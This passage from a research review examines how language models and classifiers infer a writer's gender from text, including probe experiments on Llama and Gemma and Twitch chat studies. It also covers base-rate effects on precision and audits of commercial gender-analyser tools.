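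A probe can also fail on text unlike its training data. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 100 ordinary requests with stated facts about the user placed in front. For Llama 3.1, the probes had a macro F1 of 0.99 on more text of the same kind and 0.43 on real conversations. Two other models showed the same drop. The scores cover 13 traits, not gender alone. For real conversations, the probes were scored against the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, because the users' true traits were unknown. Probes trained on real conversations scored about 0.70 on them.

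### One emoji at a time

In August 2026, an informal experiment used probes modelled on Chen and colleagues' to measure the effect of single cues. The experimenter edited 48 neutral messages about subjects such as travel, cooking and tech support, changing one feature at a time. The edits included adding an emoji, slang or typos, making the grammar more complex, and having the writer disclose something about themselves. This produced 520 pairs of messages. The main model was the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which is tiny by current standards.

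Emoji shifted the gender reading more than any other edit, by an average of 0.62 on the log-odds scale, about 18 times the shift from a random edit. Disclosures came next, followed by emotional framing, slang, and changes to spelling and punctuation. British spelling and expanded contractions ("I am" for "I'm") had almost no effect. Moving the emoji from the end of the message to the middle preserved 89% of its effect on the gender and socioeconomic status readings.

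Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant pairs, always from male to female. Almost every message was predicted male to begin with, so it could only change in that direction. The experiment averaged 52 pairs for each kind of edit, so 15% is probably fewer than ten messages. The average shift of 0.62 in log-odds multiplies the odds that the writer is a woman by about 1.9, which would lower a prediction of 94% male only to 89%. The messages whose predicted gender changed must have started closer to 50%, or shifted much more than average.

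Emoji do carry some information about gender, as the Twitter studies found, so a shift towards "female" is not absurd. The starting point is harder to defend, as readings for a few phrases show:

| Message | Probability of "male" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| "As a dad of three" | 99.6% | 5.5 |
| "My husband and I" | 97% | 3.5 |
| "My wife and I" | 95% | 2.9 |
| A neutral question | 94% | 2.75 |
| "As a mum of three" | 50% | 0 |

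"Dad" and "mum" move the reading by 2.75 in opposite directions, which changes the odds by a factor of about 16. The neutral reading already favours a man by 16 to 1, so "mum" only brings the odds back to even.

The neutral reading acts as the prior odds in naive Bayes. Among the people who donated their ChatGPT histories, men outnumbered women by about 2 to 1. Starting from those odds, the same shift would make "As a mum of three" 89% female, which is still too low, since almost everyone who calls herself a mum is a woman. The probe's default is therefore too strongly male, and the probe also gives too little weight to one of the clearest clues to a writer's gender.

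The reading for "My husband and I" is stranger, because a writer who uses the phrase is more likely to be a woman. The probe may be responding to any male word, even one for somebody else, which would be the familiar confusion between the writer and the person written about. The experimenter suspects that the ranking of these phrases would not hold up with more examples, since each reading comes from only one.

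The experimenter retrained the probes on three larger models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) and ran all 520 pairs again. The ranking of which edits affected which traits was very similar, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. Relative to random edits, the emoji effect on gender was nearly as large in Gemma 2 as in the original model, but less than half as large in the other two. These models are also small, and similar probes could share flaws.

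### Topics against a stated gender

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether a model retains a user's stated gender when the conversation turns to subjects that people associate with another gender. They used templates to write the user's side of 14,000 conversations. The user introduced themselves, with or without stating a trait such as gender, then spent six rounds asking about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypes, such as beer for men and clothing design for women. The researchers took most of the stereotypes from 141 social science articles.

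They tested the same versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and measured the guess in four ways. First, they used a probe on the model's activations that, unlike the probes in the emoji experiment, could output "no information". Second, they checked which gender word the model rated most likely after "I think the gender of this user is". Third, they asked the model directly, "What is my gender?" Fourth, they asked indirectly, for instance by requesting a third-person story about the user's favourite hobby, and looked for gendered words in the reply.

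The table shows results for users who said they were women and then discussed stereotypically male subjects. The figures in brackets are for women who discussed neutral subjects.

| Share of conversations or answers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads "female" | 69% (99%) | 55% (91%) |
| "Female" is the likeliest gender word | 82% (100%) | 71% (100%) |
| Direct answer names only "female" | 4% (8%) | 98% (95%) |
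| Indirect answers mention only "female" | 41% (52%) | 54% (59%) |

The topic of conversation changed the probe's classification in both models, even though the user had stated her gender. The same happened to men who discussed stereotypically female topics. In Gemma 2, the probe classified them as men in 56% of conversations, down from nearly 100%, and as women in 41%. In that model, the probe misclassified nonbinary users most often, labeling 60% of them as women after stereotypically female topics and 56% as men after stereotypically male ones.

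Llama 3.1's results show why it helps to consider probe predictions and the model's answers separately. Its probe no longer identified almost half of the women as female, yet when the user asked their gender, the model correctly answered "female" 98% of the time. The model could still retrieve the user's stated gender from the conversation. Some of the errors may come from the probe rather than the model. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions, such as "Hi, I'm a woman", and Holmov and colleagues' results suggest that probes trained that way transfer badly to ordinary conversation.

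Gemma 2 showed the opposite pattern. It almost never named a gender when asked, usually because it declined to answer, but the subjects affected what it wrote. After male subjects, 8% of its indirect answers about women mentioned only "male", compared with none after neutral subjects. For nonbinary users, 23% to 26% of indirect answers used the stereotyped gender, up from 3% and 14%. Gemma 2's refusal to answer the direct question is therefore a poor guide to what it will assume in a story.

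When the user had not stated a gender, stereotyped subjects had a larger effect. Six rounds about stereotypically female subjects raised the share of Gemma 2 conversations that the probe classified as a woman's from 36% to 93%. In Llama 3.1 the share rose from almost zero to 20%, and in OLMo 2 it stayed at zero. But OLMo 2 rated "female" the most likely word in 74% of these conversations, up from 16%. None of the three models named a gender when asked directly.

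### Whether the default is male

The neutral conversations in the same study show what each model guesses when it has almost no evidence. Each cell gives the share for "female" followed by the share for "male".

| Measure | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 36%, 61% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 2% |
| Likeliest gender word | 76%, 25% | 100%, 0% | 16%, 85% |
| Direct answer | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
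| Indirect answers | 20%, 20% | 18%, 8% | 9%, 21% |

Whether a model defaults to male depends on the model and on how the default is measured. Gemma 2 leans male by the probe but female by its choice of word. For Llama 3.1, the probe gives "no information" in nearly every conversation, but the likeliest word is always "female". Holmov and colleagues got a different result from the same version of Llama 3.1. They averaged its internal representation of users over tens of thousands of real conversations and adversarial prompts, and found that it represented the typical user as male, though with low confidence. Two newer models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, gave the same result. Holmov and colleagues note that the mix of conversations probably shaped this average.

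Part of the disagreement comes from which answers were allowed. Holmov and colleagues' multiple-choice questions allowed "male", "female" and "non-binary", but not "unknown". The probes in the emoji experiment had only two possible answers, so even a neutral message had to be classified as male or female. That classification depends partly on the constant b, which comes from the probe's training conversations. The 94% reading may therefore reflect the probe as much as the model.

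Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, tested models' default guesses by asking for them directly. They took 212 questions with no names, pronouns or other explicit demographic markers, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and asked 18 models to work out the writer's gender, race, income, education and location. For gender, the prompt listed only "Male" and "Female". They count any guess as a mistake, because the right response is to say that the question does not reveal the trait.

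GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed the writer's gender almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models that guessed chose "male" more often. GPT-4.1 Mini labelled 157 writers male and 53 female, and Llama-3.3-70B labelled 105 male and 64 female. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "female" more often, labelling 57 writers male and 82 female.

These counts help explain the errors on ChatGPT histories, where Llama-3.3-70B answered "Male" for 77% of the people it classified. On neutral questions, 62% of its guesses were male. The two sets of text are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but the model's mild lean towards guessing "Male" seems to explain only part of the errors. Technical subjects probably explain much of the rest.

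The models' explanations also suggest that they default to "male". Panda and colleagues found that models often gave no reason for "male" or called it statistically common, but tended to justify "female" with a specific association, such as caring, teaching or planning a trip. The models linked software, finance and cybersecurity to men. As with the ChatGPT histories, the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

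Some of these questions are less neutral than the researchers assumed. One asks about best practices for ethical hacking, which more men than women probably want to know. "Male" would be a slightly better guess than a coin toss, though still a poor basis for treating the writer as a man. The models also had no "unknown" option, so a high guessing rate partly measures their willingness to follow instructions. When the researchers added that option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, guesses about gender almost disappeared. They made both changes in the same prompt, so the result does not show which one caused the drop.

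### Whether the replies change

A model's default guess matters less if it doesn't affect the reply. The emoji experiment included one test of this, in which a user asked for practical advice on staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The probe rated the original message 88% male. With one emoji added, the rating changed to 90% female, and the reply put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but steered the model back towards "male", that added emphasis disappeared.

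The steering makes this better evidence than the emoji alone, since a writer of any gender might use an emoji to express worry. But the test covers only one question and one model, and steering can change more than its target. When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 towards a particular kind of user, 78% of its answers about the intended trait changed, but so did 37% of its answers about other traits. In the flight example, steering towards "male" could also have steered the model towards "calm".

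Larger interventions do alter replies. Holmov and colleagues changed a story's protagonist and a film recommendation by editing the model's internal picture of the user. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that users the model assumed to be men got longer and more detailed responses than those it assumed to be women. But steering Llama 3.1 from "female" to "male" did not change how often it refused harmful requests any more than a random push of the same size did.

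All of these tests force a guess into the model and then look for its effects. Panda and colleagues instead looked for the effects of guesses that models make on their own. For each question, they compared a model's ordinary reply with replies written for a man and for a woman. The ordinary reply was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For questions GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the ordinary reply's average distance was 0.93 from the version for a man and 0.96 from the version for a woman. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the guess shapes the reply.

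The topic of the question could produce the same pattern without any such influence. A question about caring for a patient may lead a model both to guess "female" and to write in a warm style like the one it uses when told that the reader is a woman. The gaps are also small, and the effect was close to zero for the questions Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed to men.

A much stronger assumption had no visible effect on replies in one test. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemma that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. Another model rated 1,000 real chatbot prompts for how likely they were to bring out that assumption, and the researchers kept 57. They drew 200 replies to each prompt from the trained version and 200 from the original. In both, fewer than 7% of replies assumed a female user, with no significant difference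 between them. The judges counted only replies that assumed a female user, so they would have missed other effects, such as shorter or more reassuring replies.

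## Gender and prediction in game-streaming chat

The language models in those experiments read text that one person had written to a chatbot or that an experimenter had made up. A Twitch viewer writes to a streamer and a crowd of strangers at once, often in two or three words, about a video that someone reading the chat log later cannot see. The best-known study of gender in such chat is still by Nakandala and colleagues, who obtained every public chat message from 26 August to 10 November 2014. They trained classifiers for three tasks and reached 96% accuracy on one. The correct answer in all three depends on the gender of streamers, and the researchers did not know the gender of any viewer.

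### Four hundred streamers

The collection holds 1,275,396,751 messages from 6.7 million accounts in 927,247 channels. To find streamers whose gender they could label, the researchers ranked the channels by number of messages and watched archived video from the top 1,000. They found 102 women among the streamers who used a webcam and kept the 99 whose profiles were in English. They found another 101 women in a random sample of channels ranked between 1,000 and 16,000. For each of the 200 women, they picked a man whose channel had about as many messages. The 400 channels together had 71 million messages, about 6% of the total.

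The matching matters because men's channels were busier on average, and busy chats contain shorter messages and more emotes, the small images that viewers post by typing a name. Without it, a classifier might have distinguished women's channels from men's by how busy they were. However, the researchers did not match channels by game. If the women in the sample played different games from the men, talk about those games would separate the two groups, whatever viewers thought of the streamer.

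To find the words that set the two sets of chats apart, the researchers compared the odds of each word in women's channels with its odds in men's channels. They first added counts from a background text, here the whole of Twitch chat, so that rare words could not dominate the list:

δ = log[(y₁ + α) ÷ (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₂ + α) ÷ (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in women's and men's channels, n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words in those channels, α is the word's count in the background and α₀ is the size of the background. Words are ranked by z-score, which is δ divided by its standard error, √(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)).

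Suppose each of the three texts has a million words. A word that occurs 300 times in women's channels, 100 times in men's and 200 times in the background has a δ of 0.51 and a z-score of 7. A word with counts of 3, 1 and 2 has the same δ but a z-score of 0.7, so it ranks much lower.

Chat differed strongly between the 100 busiest channels of each gender. Women's channels over-represented words about the streamer's looks and body, such as "cute", "beautiful" and "hair", along with "marry", while men's channels over-represented words about the game. In less busy channels, the objectifying words were no longer among the most over-represented, and women's channels stood out for "hello", "bye", "song" and "warning". The researchers suggest that "warning" reflects stricter moderation.

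Pronouns also varied with channel size. In busy channels, viewers mostly referred to the streamer as "he" or "she", as spectators do at a match, but objectifying remarks addressed female streamers as "you". In smaller channels, "you" was normal for everyone.

In an earlier version of the paper, Nakandala and colleagues give z-scores from 17 to 175 for the listed words. The scores are that high because there was so much chat, and they do not measure how common the remarks were. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common such remarks are. For this study, a language model labeled 20.2 million messages from 4,452 popular streams between June 2024 and November 2025. The model marked 2.4% of the messages as toxic. Misogyny, a category that includes sexual objectification, was the main or secondary label for about 5% of those, or roughly one in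 800 of all messages. That figure covers all streamers, and the rate in popular women's channels may be much higher.

### Three predictions, none of them the viewer's gender

Each document the researchers classified combined many messages, such as all the chat in one channel or everything one viewer had typed. They converted the documents into numbers in two ways. The first, a bag of words, used 10,000 terms and gave more weight to a term that was frequent in one document and rare in others. The second, a document embedding, came from doc2vec, a program that assigns each document 100 numbers and adjusts them until they predict the document's words well. In both cases, the researchers trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the documents and used it to classify the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every document had been classified.

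| What the classifier predicted | Text it used | Blind guessing | Bag of words | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the streamer is a woman or a man | All chat in the channel | 50% | 74% | 87% |
| Whether a viewer posts only in women's channels or only in men's | All the viewer's messages | 52% | 96% | 88% |
| Whether a mixed viewer's messages came from women's or men's channels | The viewer's messages in one kind of channel | about 50% | 91% | 81% |

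Before predicting the streamer's gender, the researchers deleted 18 giveaway words, including "she", "dude" and "lady". The classifier, which used embeddings, was still right for 87% of the channels. The words closest to "female" were mostly compliments and remarks about appearance, and those closest to "male" included "attempts", "reset", "fastest" and "glitch". Several of the "male" words are common in speedrunning, in which players try to finish a game as quickly as possible, so the classifier may partly have learned what kinds of stream the men ran.

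The reported margins of error are 0.11% for the bag of words and 0.07% for the embeddings. These are far too narrow for tests on 80 channels at a time, where chance alone would move the results by about 10 and 7 percentage points, respectively. The margins are probably proportions, 0.11 and 0.07, with a percent sign added by mistake.

The 96% figure is for viewers, and it is the one readers can most easily mistake for a result about viewers' gender. Of the 1,818,028 people who had posted at least once in the 400 channels, 93,898 had posted at least 100 messages, the minimum the researchers set to have enough text. Of those, 42,068 had posted only in women's channels or only in men's. The paper calls those who posted only in women's channels "female-only viewers", but the term covers viewers of any gender who posted in some of the 200 women's channels and none of the 200 men's. They may have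 posted in men's channels among the roughly 900,000 other channels on Twitch.

The published text gives 20,185 viewers of men's channels only and 21,883 of women's only, while the table gives the reverse. The table is probably right, because the researchers drew 10,000 of these viewers at random and 4,802 were from the women's-channel group, close to the 4,798 expected if that group had 20,185 viewers.

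The bag of words did 22 points better on viewers than on channels, while the embeddings did about equally well on both. Streamers' names account for most of the difference. A streamer's name is little help in labelling an unfamiliar channel, because the classifier was not trained on that name with a gender label. But a busy channel has thousands of viewers, some in the training set and some in the test set. If training viewers who type "kaceytron" post only in women's channels, the classifier gives a test viewer who types it the same label. It is identifying the channel the viewer watches, and the streamer's gender follows from the channel.

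The researchers identified this problem themselves. They left names and channel-specific emotes in the text because they had no systematic way to remove them, and these made up most of the strongest terms in the bag of words. The 96% would probably fall a long way on a new set of streamers. The 88% from embeddings depends less on names, although the doc2vec input also included them.

Both figures also describe an unusual group of 42,068 viewers, 2.3% of the people who posted in these channels. The test excluded everyone with fewer than 100 messages and the 55% of frequent posters who wrote in both kinds of channel.

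Within the group, the preference for women's or men's channels is real, but its cause is less clear. Of viewers who had posted in at least five of the channels, 16% had posted only in women's or only in men's, compared with no more than 6% if each choice were a coin toss. Of those who had posted in at least ten, 8% had posted only in women's channels, compared with about one in a thousand by coin toss. Viewers choose channels by game, by language and by which streamers appear together, and any of these could sort them by the streamer's gender even if they don't care about it.

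The doc2vec map of viewers fits this, with clusters around particular games (such as League of Legends and Dark Souls), particular streamers, Spanish speakers and well-known moderators. The researchers also used eight pairs of words to measure where each viewer lay between game talk and talk about bodies. For each pair, they subtracted the numbers for the game word from those for the objectifying word to get a direction, then measured how far each viewer's own list of numbers pointed that way. People who posted only in women's channels leaned towards objectifying words, and people who posted only in men's channels leaned towards game words.

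A few channels may account for much of that lean. One cluster of viewers who used especially objectifying language belonged to Kaceytron, a streamer who jokingly played up the stereotype of the attention-seeking woman gamer. She was known for not banning anyone or filtering chat.

### The same viewers in two kinds of channel

The most informative test on the question of a writer's own gender used 2,734 viewers who had written 40% to 60% of their messages in women's channels. The researchers separated each viewer's messages by the streamer's gender and trained classifiers to tell which kind of channel a set of messages came from. The bag-of-words classifier was right 91% of the time, again with help from streamers' names, and the embedding classifier was right 81% of the time.

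The same people wrote both sets of messages, so their own gender cannot explain the difference. They wrote "beautiful", "cute" and "marry" in women's channels and "replay" and "comeback" in men's. Nakandala and colleagues conclude that objectifying language is not confined to viewers who seek out women's channels. The result also extends the finding from the e-mail experiments with "netpals" that a partner's style can shape a message more than the writer's gender does. The Twitch data cannot separate the effect of the streamer from that of the game, since viewers who change channels often change games too.

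The same word can suggest a woman writer on one platform and a man on another. On Twitter, women used "omg" and "love" more often than men, so a classifier trained on tweets treats both words as signs that the writer is a woman. On Twitch, both words were typical of chat in popular women's channels. If most people writing in those channels are men, the words may mainly show that a man is talking to a woman. The imaginary viewer whose sister "would love this" used both words. A classifier trained on tweets would lean towards labelling the viewer a woman, while one trained on Twitch channels would lean towards labelling the streamer a woman.

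Comments on science videos give little support to the idea that women mostly watch women, which would make it possible to infer a viewer's gender from the streamer's. *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (2025) reports that women made up 41.6% of commenters on female TikTokers' videos and 39.6% on male TikTokers' videos, a difference of two percentage points. The researchers inferred the commenters' gender, and science videos attract a different public from game streams. The difference may also be larger among viewers who post only in women's channels or only in men's than among occasional commenters. But if Twitch were similar, even a perfect classifier of channel preference would reveal almost nothing about a viewer's gender.

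### How little one viewer writes

Most viewers write far fewer messages than the 100 in that study. *The Spread of Virtual Gifting in Live Streaming* (2025) covers 18,657 randomly chosen English-language streams from September 2022, in which 956,328 people posted 11.3 million messages, an average of about 12 each. *Analyzing Pokémon and Mario Streamers' Twitch Chat with LLM-based User Embeddings* (2024) uses chat that researchers saved while watching three streams. People sent between 5 and 10 messages on average, and most sent no more than 10.

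Logging chat across the whole site captures more messages from each person. *Towards Predicting the Subscription Status of Twitch.tv Users* (Kobs, Potthast and colleagues, 2020) describes a prediction contest whose organisers collected nearly all English-language chat from January 2020. Their training data averaged 52 messages per person, and the 2014 collection averaged 190 over 76 days. Messages are spread very unevenly across people, though. Only about 15% of the people in the 2014 data posted 100 messages or more, and bots (automated accounts) raise the averages.

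The messages are also short. Of the 20.2 million that Fuchs and colleagues collected, 34.7% were a single word. They set aside another, overlapping group (14.4%) because the messages came from known bots or were stock replies such as "hi", "yes" and "gg" (for "good game"). Length varies with the subject. In *ToxiTwitch*, Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi (2026) found that comments typically had 0 to 5 words in a channel for the game League of Legends and 10 to 15 in a channel for political talk.

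At six words a message, 12 messages come to about 70 words, or a few tweets' worth. Chat from one stream should reveal no more about gender than a few tweets do, because so many of the words are ones everybody types.

### Emotes

The emote "LUL" appears on screen as a laughing face, but the chat log that a program reads contains only the word. Emotes change constantly. *FeelsGoodMan* (Dolin, d'Hauthuille and Vattani, 2021) puts the total at 8.06 million, with more than 400,000 in use within a week. In its data, emotes made up a third of all the different words but only about 5% of the words people typed, since most emotes are rare.

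The share is much higher in busy channels, where emotes often exceed 30% of what viewers type (Ból, Drożdż and colleagues, 2026, *Some Twitch chats exhibit multifractal characteristics resembling stream-of-consciousness narrative*). Ansari and colleagues counted an average of 0.72 emotes per comment in the League of Legends channel and 1.40 in the political one, though they had chosen comments with many emotes.

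In each channel, more than 80% of the emotes were specific to that channel, and most of these require a paid subscription. Ansari and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, what emotes meant. It explained 93 of 100 emotes that work across the whole site, but only 72 of 318 channel-specific emotes in one channel and 145 of 736 in the other. A larger model would probably know more, but channels keep adding new emotes.

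Emotes matter for inference because they carry much of what a message expresses. When Dolin and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether messages were positive, neutral or negative, features containing emotes made up 21% of the total but provided 54% of the predictive weight. Nobody seems to have measured whether emotes also carry information about gender. Adding one emoji pushed a small model's guess about the writer towards "female", but a model may not treat "PogChamp", a typed word that viewers use to express amazement, the same way as a heart.

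Emotes also change meaning over time. Dolin and colleagues describe how far-right posters took over the cartoon frog behind the "FeelsGoodMan" emote in the early 2010s. In the Twitch data, the emote mostly had its literal sense again. A clue learned in one year may therefore be wrong in another, as happened with emoticons on Twitter.

### Speed, repetition and shared voices

In *Information Overload in Group Communication*, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) studied the same 2014 messages as the gender study, in five-minute blocks. As a chat became more active, each person posted more until the whole channel reached about 40 messages per block, and less after that. Messages also became shorter and contained more emotes as activity increased, and past about 200 messages per block viewers almost stopped asking questions.

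The researchers measured repetition by joining the messages in a block and compressing them like a computer file. Repetitive text shrinks more, and busy chats shrank the most. About half of individual users followed the rise and fall in posting, so the pattern did not come only from mixing quiet channels with busy ones.

Chat speed is a serious problem for inferring gender from style. In the Turkish chat study, style features such as message length and smileys were more reliable than words when there was little text per person. On Twitch, these features depend on how fast the chat moves. A woman who writes full sentences in a channel with 50 viewers may type one emote at a time in a channel with 20,000, and a style classifier would treat her messages as the work of two different people.

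Ford, tsaasan and colleagues, in *Chat Speed OP*, looked more closely at what viewers do in fast chats. They took two runs of 50 messages from each of ten channels for the card game Hearthstone, five with more than 10,000 viewers and five with fewer than 2,000. They counted "lexical items", meaning units such as a word, a set phrase or an emote.

| Average per 50 messages | Large chats | Small chats |
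|---|---|---|
| Lines per second | 1.74 | 0.27 |
| People posting | 47 | 25 |
| Lexical items per message | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Different lexical items | 85 | 169 |
| Distinct "voices" | 29 | 26 |

In the large chats, 47 people wrote 50 messages in about half a minute, so almost everyone wrote only once. Messages were about six words long in both kinds of chat, but in the large chats more of the words came from repeated phrases and emotes. In this study, a voice is a stance or manner of speaking that several people can adopt. One example is SMOrc, an emote of an orc. People who use it often type in capitals and crude grammar and urge the streamer to attack without thinking. Another is the copypasta, a block of text that viewers paste repeatedly with small changes.

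Ford and colleagues conclude that taking part in a massive chat is less about individual identity than about joining a crowd, and they liken it to chanting in a stadium. This undermines the assumption of gender classifiers that the words come from the writer. A viewer shouting in capitals as SMOrc is following a script that many others know, and a pasted paragraph may contain details about its original author. If a viewer pastes a joke that begins "my wife left me", a model could easily infer that the viewer is a man.

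The ten channels are a small sample, and the researchers coded the messages by hand, but a recent statistical study found something similar. Ból and colleagues converted nine chats from three top streamers into sequences of message lengths, counting each emote as one word. The length of a message was related to the lengths of messages long before it, which would not happen if people wrote independently of one another. Ból's team chose these chats for their especially varied patterns, and found the strongest form of the pattern in only some of them. Still, the study shows that the crowd's state affects message length, which some classifiers treat as personal style.

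Much of what viewers type is addressed to bots. Lindroos, Toivanen and colleagues, in *Participant profiling on Twitch based on chat activity and message content*, studied some 225,000 messages from Finnish broadcasts of two Counter-Strike tournaments. They sorted participants into six groups by activity, and the largest group consisted of people who posted a single message in the tournament. Sorting by content gave 11 groups. On one channel in 2023, over 48% of participants belonged to groups that mostly typed bot commands. The most common command was "!grandiosa", the name of a frozen-pizza brand, which viewers typed 7,849 times, apparently to enter giveaways. Such a message shows at most that the writer wanted to win something, so it is no help in inferring gender.

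Game vocabulary can seem to reveal a writer's gender. But viewers of League of Legends write about "junglers" and "Thresh", a position and a character in the game, because the stream is about them. On Twitter, men mentioned things by name more often than women did, and Llama-3.3-70B gave questions about technical subjects as reasons for guessing "male". A system that used these cues would treat almost every message on a game channel as evidence for a man, including messages from women. A fair classifier would have to learn how women and men write differently about the same game, and that requires chat from viewers whose gender is known.

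### Predicting who pays for a subscription

Researchers have also used Twitch chat to predict other things about viewers, such as whether they subscribe to a channel for a monthly fee. Twitch records subscriptions, so these predictions can be checked reliably. Kobs and colleagues gave contestants over 400 million messages and asked them to predict whether a given viewer subscribed to a given channel. The test set had 90,000 viewer-channel pairs, with about seven messages per pair, and half of its viewers did not appear in the training data.

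The best entry, described in *Team voyTECH* (Bayer and Zouzias, 2020), had an F1 score of 0.343 for subscribers. Only 8% of the pairs in the training data were subscriptions. If the test set had the same share, answering "subscribed" every time would score 0.15, so the entry had some predictive power, but not much. It ignored what people wrote, apart from simple measures such as message length, and relied on how often viewers posted, for how long, in which channels and during which games. Bayer and Zouzias found that this worked better than modelling the content, and the entry that relied most on the text came last.

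A subscription reflects a viewer's relationship with one channel, so activity is a natural clue to it, but the same might not be true of gender. The contest shows that seven chat messages may reveal little about a person, even with hundreds of millions of examples to learn from. Another team found little difference between the words subscribers and non-subscribers used.

One entry exploited a leak much like the streamers' names in the gender study. Subscribers can use exclusive emotes, which usually begin with a lower-case prefix based on the streamer's name. The organisers had forgotten to remove these emotes, so a viewer who typed one of a channel's own was very probably a subscriber. The entry still finished third out of four, because many subscribers never use such emotes and the program predicted "not subscribed" for any unseen channel.

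### Moving an error rate to a Twitch audience

Testing guesses about viewers' gender requires both their stated gender and their chat messages, and no published study of Twitch appears to have both. *The Other Side of the Screen* (2025) surveyed about 40 people who watch software and game-development streams and asked their gender, but it studied why they watch and did not try to predict anything from their messages. Men made up 92.3% of the respondents, with two women, one nonbinary person and one who declined to answer. A small survey about programming streams can't represent Twitch as a whole, but it shows that a stream's audience can be heavily skewed toward one gender.

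The best available substitute is to use error rates measured elsewhere. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, Llama-3.3-70B identified 50% of the women and mistook 8% of the men for women. For another 3% of the men it gave no usable answer. Suppose the model had the same error rates on the chat of 1,000 viewers, 200 of them women, a share assumed for illustration.

The model would correctly label 100 of the 200 women "Female" and wrongly give 64 of the 800 men the same label. Its precision would be 61% (100 of 164), compared with 76% in the original study. The drop comes entirely from the larger share of men in the audience.

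Accuracy moves in the other direction. The model would correctly classify the 100 women and about 715 men, or roughly 82% of the audience. Always answering "man" would be right for 80%.

| Women in the audience | Precision for women | Model's accuracy | Always "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34%, as in the ChatGPT study | 76% | 76% | 66% |
| 20% | 61% | 82% | 80% |
| 10% | 41% | 85% | 90% |

If women made up less than about 17% of users, the model would be less accurate than a program that ignored the chat and labelled everyone "Male". If they made up 5%, roughly their share in the programming survey, only one in four people the model labelled "Female" would be a woman.

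A company could make the model more cautious by giving it the expected share of women in the audience. The model would then answer "Female" only on stronger evidence, so it would be more precise but identify fewer of the women. This requires a reliable estimate of the audience's gender mix, which probably differs from one channel to the next.

These calculations assume that the error rates would be the same on Twitch, which is optimistic. The model had at least several hundred messages from a typical ChatGPT donor, many of them about the person's own work, health or family, while a viewer may write only a dozen fragments in one stream. Game talk would probably lead the model to miss more women, since it already tended to read technical subjects as male. If it found only 30% of the women and misread the same share of men, precision in the audience of 1,000 would fall from 61% to 48%, and accuracy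 would fall to just under the 80% achieved by always guessing "man". Affectionate messages to a woman streamer could also lead the model to mistake more men for women. If they doubled the share of men it misread to 16%, and it still found half of the women, it would label 128 men and 100 women "Female", so most of the viewers it identified as women would be men.

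## Audits and surveys: who is misread, and how people respond

Systems that guess gender differ in whom they misread. Llama-3.3-70B mostly mistook women for men in the ChatGPT histories, but at least one commercial tool does the reverse. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2023) tested three tools that anyone can use. They are the web services uClassify and Readable, and a free program from HackerFactor that, like the Gender Genie, scores a text with fixed weights for particular words. Readable and HackerFactor both claim 70% accuracy.

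### Three text analysers

The researchers ran the tools on 660,000 Reddit comments and 2.05 million Tumblr posts by men, women and nonbinary people. On Tumblr, they took each blogger's gender from the pronouns or gender stated in the blog's profile. On Reddit, writers had supplied the label for just over a fifth of the comments. The researchers labelled the rest by forum, assuming that only men post in men's forums, and so on. That assumption is doubtful, and under it any woman who posted in a men's forum would count as a man.

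| Tool | Men's Reddit comments identified | Women's Reddit comments identified | Men's Tumblr posts identified | Women's Tumblr posts identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uClassify | 13.4% | 95.1% | 15.5% | 88.8% |
| Readable | 41.0% | 54.7% | 36.9% | 46.2% |
| HackerFactor | 55.2% | 58.5% | 42.8% | 54.4% |

uClassify answered "female" for almost everyone. Its balanced accuracy on Reddit was 54%, barely better than chance. Readable looks worse than chance, but it can also answer "neutral", which the researchers counted as a mistake. Its published precision implies that when it did name a gender on Reddit, it was right about 57% of the time. HackerFactor did about as well. Low scores are no surprise for single comments, but these are far below the advertised 70%.

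None of the tools has a "nonbinary" label. uClassify labelled more than 91% of nonbinary writers' comments female on both sites, and Readable more than 47%. HackerFactor labelled 51% of their comments male on Reddit and 54% female on Tumblr. Jaiswal and colleagues interpret these results as reflecting the stereotype that nonbinary people are effeminate. uClassify's results have a simpler explanation, since it also labelled 87% of men's Reddit comments female. Readable can avoid a wrong gender label by marking a comment "neutral", but it did so for only 18% of nonbinary writers' comments on Reddit and 16.5% on Tumblr.

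The researchers then trained BERT, an older language model on which RoBERTa is based, to choose between "male", "female" and "non-binary". After training on Tumblr posts alone, it classified 38% of Reddit comments correctly, barely better than random guessing. After further training on 5,000 Reddit comments from each group, it classified 77% correctly overall and 90% of those by nonbinary writers.

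Much of that success may come from subject matter, since one of the paper's examples is a comment in which a nonbinary Reddit user discusses pronouns. ChatGPT's results fit this explanation. Given the same three answers to choose from, it correctly labelled 88% of 500 comments by nonbinary Reddit users, but only 48% of 500 posts by nonbinary Tumblr bloggers, whom the researchers had not picked from forums about gender.

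### Twitter's guesses about its users

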